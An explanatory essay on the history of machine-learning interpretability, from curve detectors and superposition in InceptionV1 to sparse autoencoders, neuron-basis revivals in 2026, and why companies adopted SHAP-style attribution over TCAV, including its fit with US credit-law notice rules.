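Their most thorough evidence concerned curve detectors, a family of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, while many researchers doubted claims about detectors for ears or faces. Curves lay in between, which made them a good test. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments:

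1. Feature visualization of these units reliably produces curves.
2. Photographs that strongly activate a unit contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain imperfect or slightly rotated curves.
3. The units respond as expected to artificial curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
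4. When a photograph that activates one unit is rotated, that unit's activation gradually fades and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
5. The weights leading into the units add up to a sensible procedure for detecting curves.
6. Later units that take input from the curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights that the team wrote by hand, following the same procedure, produce units that behave much like the originals.

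The second, third and fourth arguments use methods from neuroscience, where researchers show an animal different images and record how a brain cell responds. The last three depend on the network's weights, whose equivalents in a brain are much harder to obtain.

The fifth argument is based on the weights between layers. A curve detector takes most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before, over a 5 × 5 grid of positions. When a simpler detector has the same orientation as the curve detector, the positive weights on this grid trace the shape of the curve. When it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

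Suppose the curve passes through five of the 25 positions, with weights of 1 for the matching orientation and −1 for the opposite one. A complete arc activates the matching detector at all five positions, for a total of 5. A straight line touching the arc only in the middle might activate it once, for a total of 1. An arc that bends the other way activates the opposing detector instead, so the total is negative and the unit's output stays at zero.

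For the seventh argument, Cammarata and colleagues wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to curve detectors. On drawings of curves, these artificial neurons responded similarly to the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The procedure the team had read from the trained weights is therefore enough to detect curves. The trained neurons could also do something else, since the team could not explain many of the smaller weights.

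A test on photographs left a similar gap. One member of the team sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated a particular curve detector. Almost all of the strongest activations came from curves, but many weaker ones came from images in which he had seen none. By one estimate, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. Closer inspection showed that some of the rest came from faint curves he had missed. Olah and colleagues concluded that any other role for these units must be rare or involve weaker activations.

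This is far stronger evidence than an overlap score above 0.04. The circuits team also had some evidence about function. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and right. They inhibit each other over several layers before a later unit combines them and responds to heads facing either way. Olah reported that deleting a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. That result meets Freiesleben's second condition, at least for one unit.

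### Thousands of hours for one network

By Olah's 2020 talk, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". That share was about 80% in the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and curves. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. Even so, Olah said in the talk that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged the field to fully understand just one.

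The team expected to understand the family of curve detectors in a week but spent months on it. They had recognised the units' basic function at first glance, so most of that time went into checking the interpretation and working out the details. A quick look at a neuron takes little time, but it leaves the doubts that Freiesleben raised unresolved.

Few people were doing this work. The project was open to anyone, and its online discussion channel had more than 300 members, but only about 20 took an active part. About ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects.

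A company would have got little immediate use from this work. LIME could explain the specific prediction a user asked about without such labour. The circuits work explained parts of a network from 2014, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's overall behaviour. A company that retrained or replaced its model might also have to repeat the analysis. If universality held, researchers could build a reusable catalogue of features. If it was mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

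The circuits researchers also had different aims from Kim and colleagues, who designed TCAV for people with little expertise. Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to be more like a natural science, in which researchers make claims about a network that experiments can refute. They noted that the field judged methods more often by their usefulness than by whether they produced true statements. Their own work did well at producing true statements, but they had not designed it as a product.

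### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons in InceptionV1 were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. For that neuron, feature visualization produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share.

Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. A positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector clearly means that wheels are evidence for cars. But if each neuron has five meanings, the weight between them connects 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings, which a researcher can't consider separately. A path through three such neurons has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. Olah and colleagues described these neurons as a major challenge for their whole approach.

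Olah and colleagues thought they had seen how such neurons arise. One layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron for cars, but in the next layer the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can usually distinguish the car signal from the dog signal.

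Under superposition, a concept is still a direction in the layer's activations, but it no longer lines up with any single neuron. Studying neurons one at a time would then miss most concepts, no matter how many hours a team worked.

### Sparse autoencoders

By 2023, Olah had moved to another AI company, Anthropic, and was studying language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons are polysemantic. It instead used sparse autoencoders, which search for the directions automatically.

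A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. It converts a layer's activations, x, into a longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to reconstruct x from f. A common version minimises

‖x − Df‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. Each column of D is a direction in the layer's activations, and fᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly direction i is present. The second term penalises large fᵢ, so most of them end up at zero and only a few directions are used to represent each input.

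Suppose a layer has two neurons but encodes three concepts. Cats have the direction (1, 0), dogs (0, 1) and cars (0.6, 0.8), so both neurons are polysemantic. For one photograph, the activations are (3, 4). A cat of strength 3 with a dog of strength 4 would reconstruct these activations perfectly, and so would a car of strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the cat and dog and 5λ for the car, so training the autoencoder favors the car.

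This preference is right only if cars are more common than cats and dogs together. In general, the directions an autoencoder finds may not be the ones the network uses. A person or another model still has to work out what each direction means, and common summary measures of an autoencoder's quality often fail to show whether its directions reflect anything the network learned. But the method needs no labelled concepts, and researchers do not have to pick apart each polysemantic neuron by hand. Several AI laboratories later adopted it.

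### The return to single neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons were as sparse a basis as the directions from sparse autoencoders. This let them trace circuits through the neurons without training a second network.

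In October, Cammarata, a member of the original circuits team, made a broader challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the team had misread its own evidence. No later neuron appeared to recover the car signal from the dog neurons, as superposition would require, and Cammarata knew of no other published circuit of that kind. Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributed to flaws in the network's design. When Cammarata retrained the network with a better design but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

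Language models showed a similar change. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. For the more recent Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledged that they depend on the treatment of weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

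That last choice matters because a neuron can look polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not when judged by its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, describe a neuron that is active for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about the Gospel of John. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

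Some neurons really are polysemantic, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied a model that activates only some of its neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). When they set the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so a researcher could understand most of what the model does with a token by studying a small share of its neurons.

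A small share can still be a lot of neurons. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

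Nobody could study that many neurons at the pace of the InceptionV1 team, which took thousands of hours to understand 3,000. People had to do this work themselves in 2020, but Tigges and colleagues later used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

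## How rarely did firms use these methods, and what did they use instead?

Companies were choosing explanation tools well before AI agents could study neurons. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues asked roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations which explanation tools they used or hoped to use. The researchers knew of no earlier study of this question.

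### What organisations had deployed

About thirty of the interviewees, from some twenty organisations, described how explanations worked in practice. Roughly a third of them were executives and half were research scientists or engineers. The rest were professors who had advised companies. Feature attribution, which Bhatt and colleagues call feature importance, was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were the most common kind. Attribution accounted for six of the eight deployed uses that they tabulated:

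| Purpose of the model | Technique | Who received the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Attribution | Loan officers |
| Assessing insurance risk | Attribution | Risk analysts |
| Finding malicious reviews | Attribution | Content moderators |
| Distributing cash | Attribution | Engineers |
| Detecting smiles | Attribution | Engineers |
| Judging the sentiment of posts | Attribution | Quality assurance engineers |
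| Access to Medicare | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers |
| Detecting objects in images | Adversarial perturbation | Quality assurance engineers |

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as an extra $5,000 of income. The adversarial test measures how little an image has to change before the classifier misclassifies it. Like attribution, both techniques relate the output to the input without explaining the network's representations.

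Engineers received five of the eight explanations, and specialists who worked with the model's output received the other three. None went to people affected by the model's decisions, such as loan applicants. One reason was that explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, which helped engineers find faults but made organisations reluctant to give the explanations to the public.

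No interviewee reported deploying a global technique, although some studied them in research. Bhatt and colleagues' definition of global techniques included methods that characterise the concepts a model has learned, so this finding covers TCAV. It also covers unrelated methods, such as fitting a simpler model that imitates the original.

The study's design weakens this finding. Bhatt and colleagues chose to focus on local techniques because these were more popular. When they asked which types of explanation an organisation had used, they gave feature-based, sample-based, counterfactual and natural-language explanations as examples, so the question did not prompt people to mention concepts.

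The sample was also small. If 14% of all organisations had deployed a global technique, the chance of finding none in a random sample of twenty would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. So even if the sample had been random, finding none would have made only rates above 14% unlikely. About half of the twenty organisations were companies, and for a sample of ten companies that threshold rises to 26%.

The sample was not random, and it probably overrepresented organisations willing to try new research methods. Most belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and they included research laboratories and universities. If none of them had deployed TCAV, it is unlikely to have been widely used elsewhere in 2019.

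The remaining twenty or so interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether drift in one feature would affect predictions. One suspected that 5 features might work as well as 60. These are mostly questions about inputs, and attribution explains predictions in terms of inputs. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led these interviews. That could have influenced the account of what such teams needed, but it did not affect what the other organisations said they had deployed.

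### A credit model and a driver's face

Organization A, one of the companies Bhatt and colleagues kept anonymous, explained credit models for financial institutions. An institution's data scientists first trained a model to the accuracy they wanted. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed the model's Shapley values to check that it relied on the same features as a person would. Organization A had also tried LIME, but found that the explanations often clashed with human intuition.

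The company converted Shapley values into percentages. If φᵢ is the value for feature i, its share is

|φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|,

with a plus or minus sign to show the direction of its effect. Values of 30 for income and −10 for debt would become 75% and 25%, the second with a minus sign. Bhatt and colleagues give the example "55% of the decision was decided by your age". That sounds like an account of how the model reached its decision, but it's still only a division of the score. Loan officers had access to these explanations. Organization A hoped to show them to applicants eventually.

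It also planned to average the Shapley values over everyone who received the same prediction, for example to find which feature mattered most among applicants the model rejected. Averaging works for a table because each column means the same thing for every applicant.

Organization B, which analysed video of people driving, could not do the same with images. Its engineers used heatmaps to check that a smile detector was responding to the driver's mouth. On very small datasets, they could work out why the detector reported smiles that were not there, but they could not do this for 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps was useless, since a pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in another. The engineers considered grouping similar heatmaps, but someone would still have had to label each group.

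TCAV addresses this kind of problem because it gives one score for a whole class of images. Organization B had tried only techniques that trace gradients back to regions of an image.

The company also had a problem with correlated expressions. People raise their cheeks when they smile, and a detector meant to find raised cheeks kept responding to the mouth. One of its remedies was to divide the task. To detect drowsiness, the company trained a separate neural network for each sign that experts considered important, such as closed eyes or yawning, and fitted a simple model to their outputs.

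Organization B wanted explanations in terms of concepts, but instead of examining a trained network to get them, its engineers in effect built the concepts in by hand, much as in a concept bottleneck model. They could see how much yawning contributed to a verdict of drowsiness, but not how the yawning network recognised a yawn, so it might still have relied on some other expression that tends to accompany one.

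### What the toolkits contained

Companies that wanted explanations could install ready-made software, and the methods it included limited what they were likely to try. The table lists the methods in six toolkits, according to their makers. Integrated gradients and XRAI are attribution methods for neural networks. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a baseline to its real value, and XRAI scores regions of an image. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature.

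| Toolkit | Main methods | Default or flagship | Concept-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Explainability 360 (IBM, 2019) | Rule-based models, representative examples, contrastive explanations; later LIME and SHAP | None | One, for single images; no TCAV by 2021 |
| InterpretML (Microsoft, 2019) | Explainable Boosting Machine, LIME, SHAP, partial dependence | Explainable Boosting Machine | None at release |
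| Google Cloud's explanation service (2019) | Sampled Shapley values, integrated gradients, XRAI, similar examples | Sampled Shapley values for automatically built tabular models | None as of 2026 |
| SageMaker Clarify (Amazon, 2020) | SHAP, partial dependence | SHAP | None as of 2026 |
| Captum (Facebook) | Attribution to inputs, layers and neurons | None | TCAV, from September 2021 |
| Alibi (Seldon) | SHAP, integrated gradients, counterfactuals, similar examples | None | None as of 2026 |

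IBM's toolkit shows that companies had alternatives to attribution. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with eight methods, which did not include LIME or SHAP. One method learned high-level features from a dataset, without explaining any trained model. Another was concept-based in that it explained an image's label in terms of meaningful attributes instead of pixels, but it covered one prediction at a time and didn't describe what any layer encoded. The paper's general classification of explanations included methods for visualising layers, but the software did not.

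They also compared nine toolkits, including their own, and found that most offered some form of global explanation. So a lack of software cannot fully explain why Bhatt and colleagues found no global technique in use, though it better explains the absence of TCAV.

Microsoft's main offering was a model that needs no separate explanation. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced the Explainable Boosting Machine, which has the form

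g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, and g is a fixed function that adapts the sum to the task, such as predicting a probability. Each fⱼ is a curve that the model learns for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ represents the interaction between two features. To make a prediction, the model looks up the value of each term and adds them. A user can plot the curve for age and see exactly what the model does with age.

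The simpler model lost little accuracy on tables. Nori and colleagues measured how well several models ranked cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a dataset about income, their model scored 0.928 and XGBoost, a popular and much less transparent model, scored 0.922. On credit fraud, the scores were 0.975 and 0.981. A company with a table of customer data could therefore get an exact account of each feature's contribution without attribution software. But the account still described only input features, and the approach could not help anyone understand an existing image network.

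Amazon chose a single attribution method for every kind of model. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, explain that they selected Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version of SHAP, partly because it does not need gradients or other internals. They knew that versions tailored to particular models were faster, but chose the one that applied more widely. The service later used the same algorithm for text and images, according to *Model Explainability*, part of the documentation from Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

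Captum, a library for models built in PyTorch, came closer to explaining internals. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) described three kinds of attribution in *Captum*. The usual kind divides a prediction among the inputs, layer attribution divides it among the neurons of a hidden layer, and neuron attribution traces one neuron's activation back to the inputs. Layer attribution might show that a certain neuron contributed heavily to a zebra prediction, but the user would still have to find out what that neuron responds to in other images.

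Kokhlikyan and colleagues mentioned concept-based explanation only as an interesting direction for future work. Their interpretability library, Captum, added the concept-based method TCAV in version 0.4 on September 21, 2021, nearly four years after Kim and colleagues released it. Meta AI (2021) suggested using TCAV to check models for bias and demonstrated it on film reviews, where the concept "positive adjectives" mattered for predictions of positive sentiment. In 2026, Captum's download page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, still listed TCAV among the main algorithms.

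In June 2026, Seldon's *Alibi Explain* listed 16 methods, none of them based on concepts. Alibi's *Algorithm overview* covers methods such as anchors, which are small sets of feature values that almost always lead to the same prediction. Most of Alibi's methods for explaining individual predictions need only the model's outputs.

### TCAV at Google

Kim worked at Google and had promoted TCAV to companies from early on. *Model interpretability with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors)*, a blog post by the data science company Domino, recounts a 2018 conference talk in which she asked whether people in industry would be interested in global explanations of a trained model.

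On May 7, 2019, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented TCAV in the opening keynote of the company's annual developer conference, I/O. "We need to know how it works," he said of machine learning models, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He said TCAV could show whether stripes mattered to a zebra classifier, or whether a classifier for doctors had learned to treat being male as evidence that someone was a doctor. In *At I/O '19*, Pichai (2019) added that Google had released the code for everyone to use and would release more tools soon.

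The explanation service that Google Cloud launched on November 21, 2019, did not include TCAV. *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019) announced a tool that measures how much each "data factor" contributed to a model's output. Frey wrote that inspecting a model's structure or weights "often tells you little about a model's behavior". That is a fair description of reading raw weights, but researchers had developed TCAV and other methods to get past this difficulty, and Google's chief executive had recommended TCAV six months earlier.

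Google later added a type of explanation that uses a network's representations. Google Cloud's current documentation, *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, describes example-based explanations, which retrieve the training examples whose activations in a chosen layer are most similar to those of the input. If a model mistakes a bird for a plane and the retrieved images are all dark silhouettes of planes, the user can infer that the model needs more training images of bird silhouettes. However, the user has to recognize the silhouettes, because the service does not identify any unit or direction that encodes that concept.

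This feature works only with TensorFlow models that can output their activations, but attribution is available for every type of model the service supports. Customers can turn on attribution in the console when training tabular models that Google's software builds automatically.

TCAV did reach Google's cloud customers by another route. Wexler (2021), in *[LIT Release v0.4] New features and new data modalities in LIT*, announced in November that users could run TCAV from the interface of LIT, an open-source tool for examining models. The same release made LIT available inside Google Cloud's notebooks, where data scientists write and test code. This followed up on Pichai's speech, but customers had to choose to run LIT, a research tool separate from the service that Google sold for explaining predictions.

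### What customers ran

Hardt and colleagues at Amazon reported that in the first few months after Clarify's launch in December 2020, 64% of its jobs computed feature importance and 36% measured bias. They also reported that 54% of the explanation jobs came from Autopilot, an Amazon product that builds models automatically and had included Clarify since March 2021. Because Autopilot had attribution built in, many of those customers may never have chosen an explanation method. The figures aren't evidence that customers preferred attribution to concepts, since Clarify didn't let them choose between the two.

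Some customers did use the results deliberately. Zopa, a British financial company, computed SHAP values for a model that detects fraud. For each suspicious application, Zopa's data scientists told the underwriters which features had contributed most to the score. Germany's football league used Clarify on a model that predicts whether a shot will become a goal. Across all shots, the angle and distance to the goal mattered most to the predictions, while for one unusual goal in January 2020, pressure from defenders was among the main factors.

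Zopa also averaged its SHAP values over many applications to monitor the model as a whole. So by 2021, at least one company was using a global explanation of the kind Organization A had only planned. Being global did not prevent firms from using a method if they could compute it from attributions.

IBM's experience with clients is further evidence that companies used more than attribution. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy et al., 2021) describes a semiconductor manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree because they were comfortable reading one. IBM used a neural network to improve how the tree was trained, which raised the tree's accuracy by about 13%. After seeing which factors mattered, an engineer controlled some of them more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

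Another client used a language model to sort customer complaints. Its experts judged about 80% of IBM's contrastive explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. IBM chose these cases to show the toolkit's value, so they are weak evidence of how common such projects were.

A third client, a large financial institution, wanted its data scientists to answer four questions about their models:

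1. Which features generally matter most to the model's decisions?
2. Which features drove a particular decision?
3. Which features could change slightly and alter the decision?
4. Do similar inputs lead to the same decision?

None of these questions is about what the model has learned to represent. But Arya and colleagues found that their own toolkit had inspired some of the questions, so companies' stated needs partly reflected the software they had seen. A toolkit that included TCAV might have prompted a question about concepts. The lack of such questions is therefore weak evidence that clients had no use for explanations of concepts.

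Amazon closed Clarify, one of the products that popularised attribution, to new customers on July 30, 2026. For explanations of predictions, AWS's *Clarify availability change* directs them to another attribution tool, the SHAP library, on which Amazon had built Clarify.

### Research interest and practical use

Influence functions, like representation-level methods, attracted researchers but were rarely deployed by firms. They estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. More than half of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study favoured them for finding influential examples, but only one had deployed them. That organisation, an insurer, wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow, and it kept picking out the same few anomalous drivers, who resembled none of the customers.

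Citations measure interest rather than use, and downloads are only a slightly better measure of use. IBM's toolkit was downloaded about 26,000 times in the two years to September 2021, or roughly 35 times a day, but a download may come from a company, a student or an automated test. PyTorch users could easily run TCAV after 2021 because Captum included it, but that doesn't show how many did.

Medical imaging is the most likely place for exceptions, since doctors already have names for the signs they look for. Researchers have often tested concept-based methods there, including in the experiments on retinas, knees, skin and chest x-rays described above, but none of these research studies put concept-based explanations into routine care. Even in research on medical images, attribution seems to have remained the more familiar tool. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023),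 a survey of the field, introduced Captum as a source of integrated gradients, saliency maps and related techniques. That introduction did not mention TCAV, which the library had included for more than a year.

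## Did firms' data, costs and legal duties favour attribution?

Companies may have preferred attribution because it suited their data, models and legal duties. If so, TCAV would have stayed marginal even with perfectly reliable scores and a place in every toolkit. The argument is strongest for lenders, whose models often use tabular data and whose customers have a legal right to reasons.

### Tables and trees

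The columns in a table of loan applications are concepts that people already understand, such as income, debt and years in the current job. People can therefore understand an explanation that gives 30 points to income and 20 to debt as it stands. Kim and colleagues developed TCAV because explanations based on pixels must be translated into familiar concepts, a problem that lenders using tables rarely face.

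Some columns are harder to understand, such as the ratio of this month's card spending to a six-month average. A neural network can also combine columns into a concept that none of them records, such as self-employment in the earlier example. But a loan officer who learns that debt counted heavily against an applicant can check the debt figure and discuss it without knowing how else the model used it.

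Many of the models that firms used also had no layers to inspect, because they were built from decision trees. A decision tree puts each applicant through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether their debt exceeds $20,000, until they reach a "leaf", which gives a score. A tree ensemble, such as an XGBoost model, combines the scores of many trees, often hundreds.

TCAV cannot work on such a model, which has no activations in which to look for a direction and no useful derivatives. If a tree tests only whether debt exceeds $20,000, the score is the same at $15,000 as at $19,999, then jumps once debt passes $20,000. Its rate of change is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

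Shapley values, by contrast, are especially easy to compute for trees. Calculating them directly means working out the expected score for every possible set of known features. With T trees, at most L leaves per tree and M features, the time this takes grows in proportion to

T × L × 2ᴹ.

In 2018, Lundberg, Lee and a colleague published TreeSHAP, which reduces this to

T × L × D²,

where D is the depth of the deepest tree, meaning the largest number of tests on the way to a leaf.

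TreeSHAP needs less computation because of how the trees are structured. If a tree has a depth of 5, at most five features determine whether an applicant reaches a particular leaf. TreeSHAP follows each path once and tracks the share of feature sets of each size that would lead down it, instead of trying the sets one by one. It can also treat each tree separately, because the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' Shapley values.

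For a model with 500 trees, 32 leaves per tree, a depth of 5 and 30 features, the direct calculation takes about 500 × 32 × 2³⁰, or 17 trillion, steps. TreeSHAP takes about 500 × 32 × 5², or 400,000. That is few enough to explain every application as it arrives, without estimating the values from a sample.

### The work each explanation takes

Explaining an image classifier with TCAV involves more steps than explaining a credit model with SHAP, and more of them depend on someone's judgement.

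| Step | Credit model with SHAP | Image model with TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Inputs and outputs, or the trees for TreeSHAP | Activations and gradients |
| Choice of concepts | None, because the columns have names | The user must guess which ones matter |
| Examples | A sample of past applicants | Images of each concept, and comparison images |
| Choice of layer | None | One layer, or preferably several |
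| Checks | The comparison group and correlated columns | Repeated runs, a significance test and signs of entanglement |
| Expert time | Mostly wording the reasons, once per column | Choosing and checking each concept |
| Result | Scores for one applicant | A score for one concept and one class |

Collecting the images need not be expensive, since Kim and colleagues used only 30 per concept in one test, but the computing time can add up. Suppose a company tests ten concepts in three layers of ResNet-50, with 500 runs for each combination. It would have to compute 15,000 concept activation vectors (CAVs). At the speeds Schmalwasser and colleagues measured, this would take about 23 days on one machine with the usual method and less than five hours with theirs, which they published only in 2025.

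The table exaggerates TCAV's disadvantage because it compares methods applied to different data. A saliency map for an image model also requires no concept examples or choice of layer, but someone has to interpret every map, which Organization B could not do for its videos. TCAV takes more work at the start, but it should take less relative to saliency maps as the number of images grows. The extra work is therefore a good reason for a lender to use SHAP, but a weaker one for a company with millions of images to ignore TCAV.

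### What data and models did companies have?

Tables and simple models were common at work. In 2017, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, surveyed its users. At work, respondents most often used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Decision trees and random forests, which combine many decision trees, came next, ahead of neural networks. Respondents most often worked with relational data, which consists of linked tables. They were volunteers, not a representative sample of companies, and neural networks became more common in the following years.

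Financial companies also used AI on text and audio. In *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2021), five US regulators listed credit decisions and fraud detection, but also chatbots, analysing complaints and legal documents, and searching emails and audio for suspicious activity. So even in finance, the argument based on tabular data covers only part of what companies did with AI.

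The eight deployed uses that Bhatt and colleagues tabulated allow a rough test of whether attribution succeeded mainly because firms' data came in tables. Four of the uses probably relied on tables: loan repayment, insurance risk, cash distribution and access to Medicare. The other four concerned text or images. Attribution accounted for three of the four uses in each group, whereas we would expect it to be less common for text and images if tables were the main reason for its success.

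Eight cases that the researchers did not choose at random can't settle the matter, but they suggest that tabular data does not fully explain why companies chose attribution. Companies also used it for images of smiles and for product reviews, where the input features were not already useful concepts, although words are at least readable, unlike pixels.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a statement of reasons when a lender refuses them credit or makes the terms of an existing account worse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the Act's detailed rules (Regulation B), states in *Adverse action notification requirements* (CFPB, 2023) that the reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have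 to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a credit report and uses a credit score. The lender must then disclose the "key factors" that lowered the score, generally no more than four, in order of their effect. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B similarly advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Both laws therefore call for something close to the top of a ranked list of features.

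The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can cite the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

For a traditional scorecard, which simply adds up the points for each factor, the comparison with all applicants gives exactly the Shapley values. Let pᵢ be the applicant's points for factor i and p̄ᵢ the average points of all applicants for that factor. Whatever else is already known, learning the applicant's value for factor i changes the expected score by the same amount, so

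φᵢ = pᵢ − p̄ᵢ.

A credit scorecard adds up points for each factor, so a factor's contribution is the same whatever order the factors enter in, and averaging over the orders, as SHAP does, changes nothing. US lenders were therefore familiar with a simple form of attribution before SHAP existed. A lender that replaced its scorecard with a tree ensemble could use SHAP and keep much the same procedure.

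### From a list of features to a notice

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 60. The average score is 70, and an applicant gets 52. SHAP divides the difference of −18 among five features:

| Feature | Shapley value | Reason in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of credit limits | −14 | Card balances too high compared with credit limits |
| Length of credit history | −6 | Credit history too short |
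| Missed payments in the past year | −5 | Recent missed payments |
| Recent applications for credit | −2 | Too many recent applications for credit |
| Income | +9 | None |

The lender drops the positive value, ranks the others and replaces each feature with a sentence. Once someone has written the sentences, software can produce a notice for every refusal. TCAV scores can't be turned into notices this way, because each score describes a whole class rather than one applicant.

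Such a notice can still fail the legal test, for example because of its wording. The CFPB considered an algorithm that rejects applicants because of their profession. Giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rules, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it affects future earnings. A lender that reduces a credit limit because of where a customer shops probably can't just cite "purchasing history" either. In both cases an attribution could identify the right column, but the lender could still give an inadequate reason by choosing the nearest phrase on a standard form.

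The attribution itself can also be misleading when features are correlated. Some versions of SHAP fill in a missing feature with values from similar applicants instead of applicants in general. Suppose a model uses only income and its average score is 50. A waiter with a low income scores 20, and waiters score 40 on average because many of them have low incomes. These versions of SHAP would attribute part of the waiter's low score to occupation, even though the model doesn't use it.

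| Order of entry | Profession adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, then income | 40 − 50 = −10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Income, then profession | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Average | −5 | −25 |

Profession gets −5 points although the model never uses it. A notice that listed profession as a reason would name a factor the lender did not score. Filling in missing values from applicants in general avoids this error but can create unrealistic combinations, such as a surgeon with a waiter's income.

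The ranking also depends on the comparison group. An applicant's card balances might lower their score by 14 points compared with all applicants, but by only 5 compared with people who barely passed. If a short credit history lowers the score by 6 points in the first comparison and 8 in the second, the main reason changes from card balances to credit history. The commentary allows both comparisons, so a lender can use either ranking to explain the same refusal and still comply with the law.

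It is less clear whether a concept that a network has learned, such as self-employment, could count as a factor that a lender must disclose. The CFPB's examples do not resolve this, because they all concern facts about applicants, such as their profession or purchases. A representation-level method could help a lender find such a concept, but these rules do not require lenders to search for one.

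Attribution clearly suited US credit law. It is less clear that the law caused companies to adopt it, since none of the eight deployed explanations went to the people affected by a decision, and few directly served compliance. Some data scientists did tell Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted explanations partly to comply with current or future regulations, and one company wanted to "show your work" to customers about its underwriting decisions. But these people worked in teams that did not yet use explanation tools.

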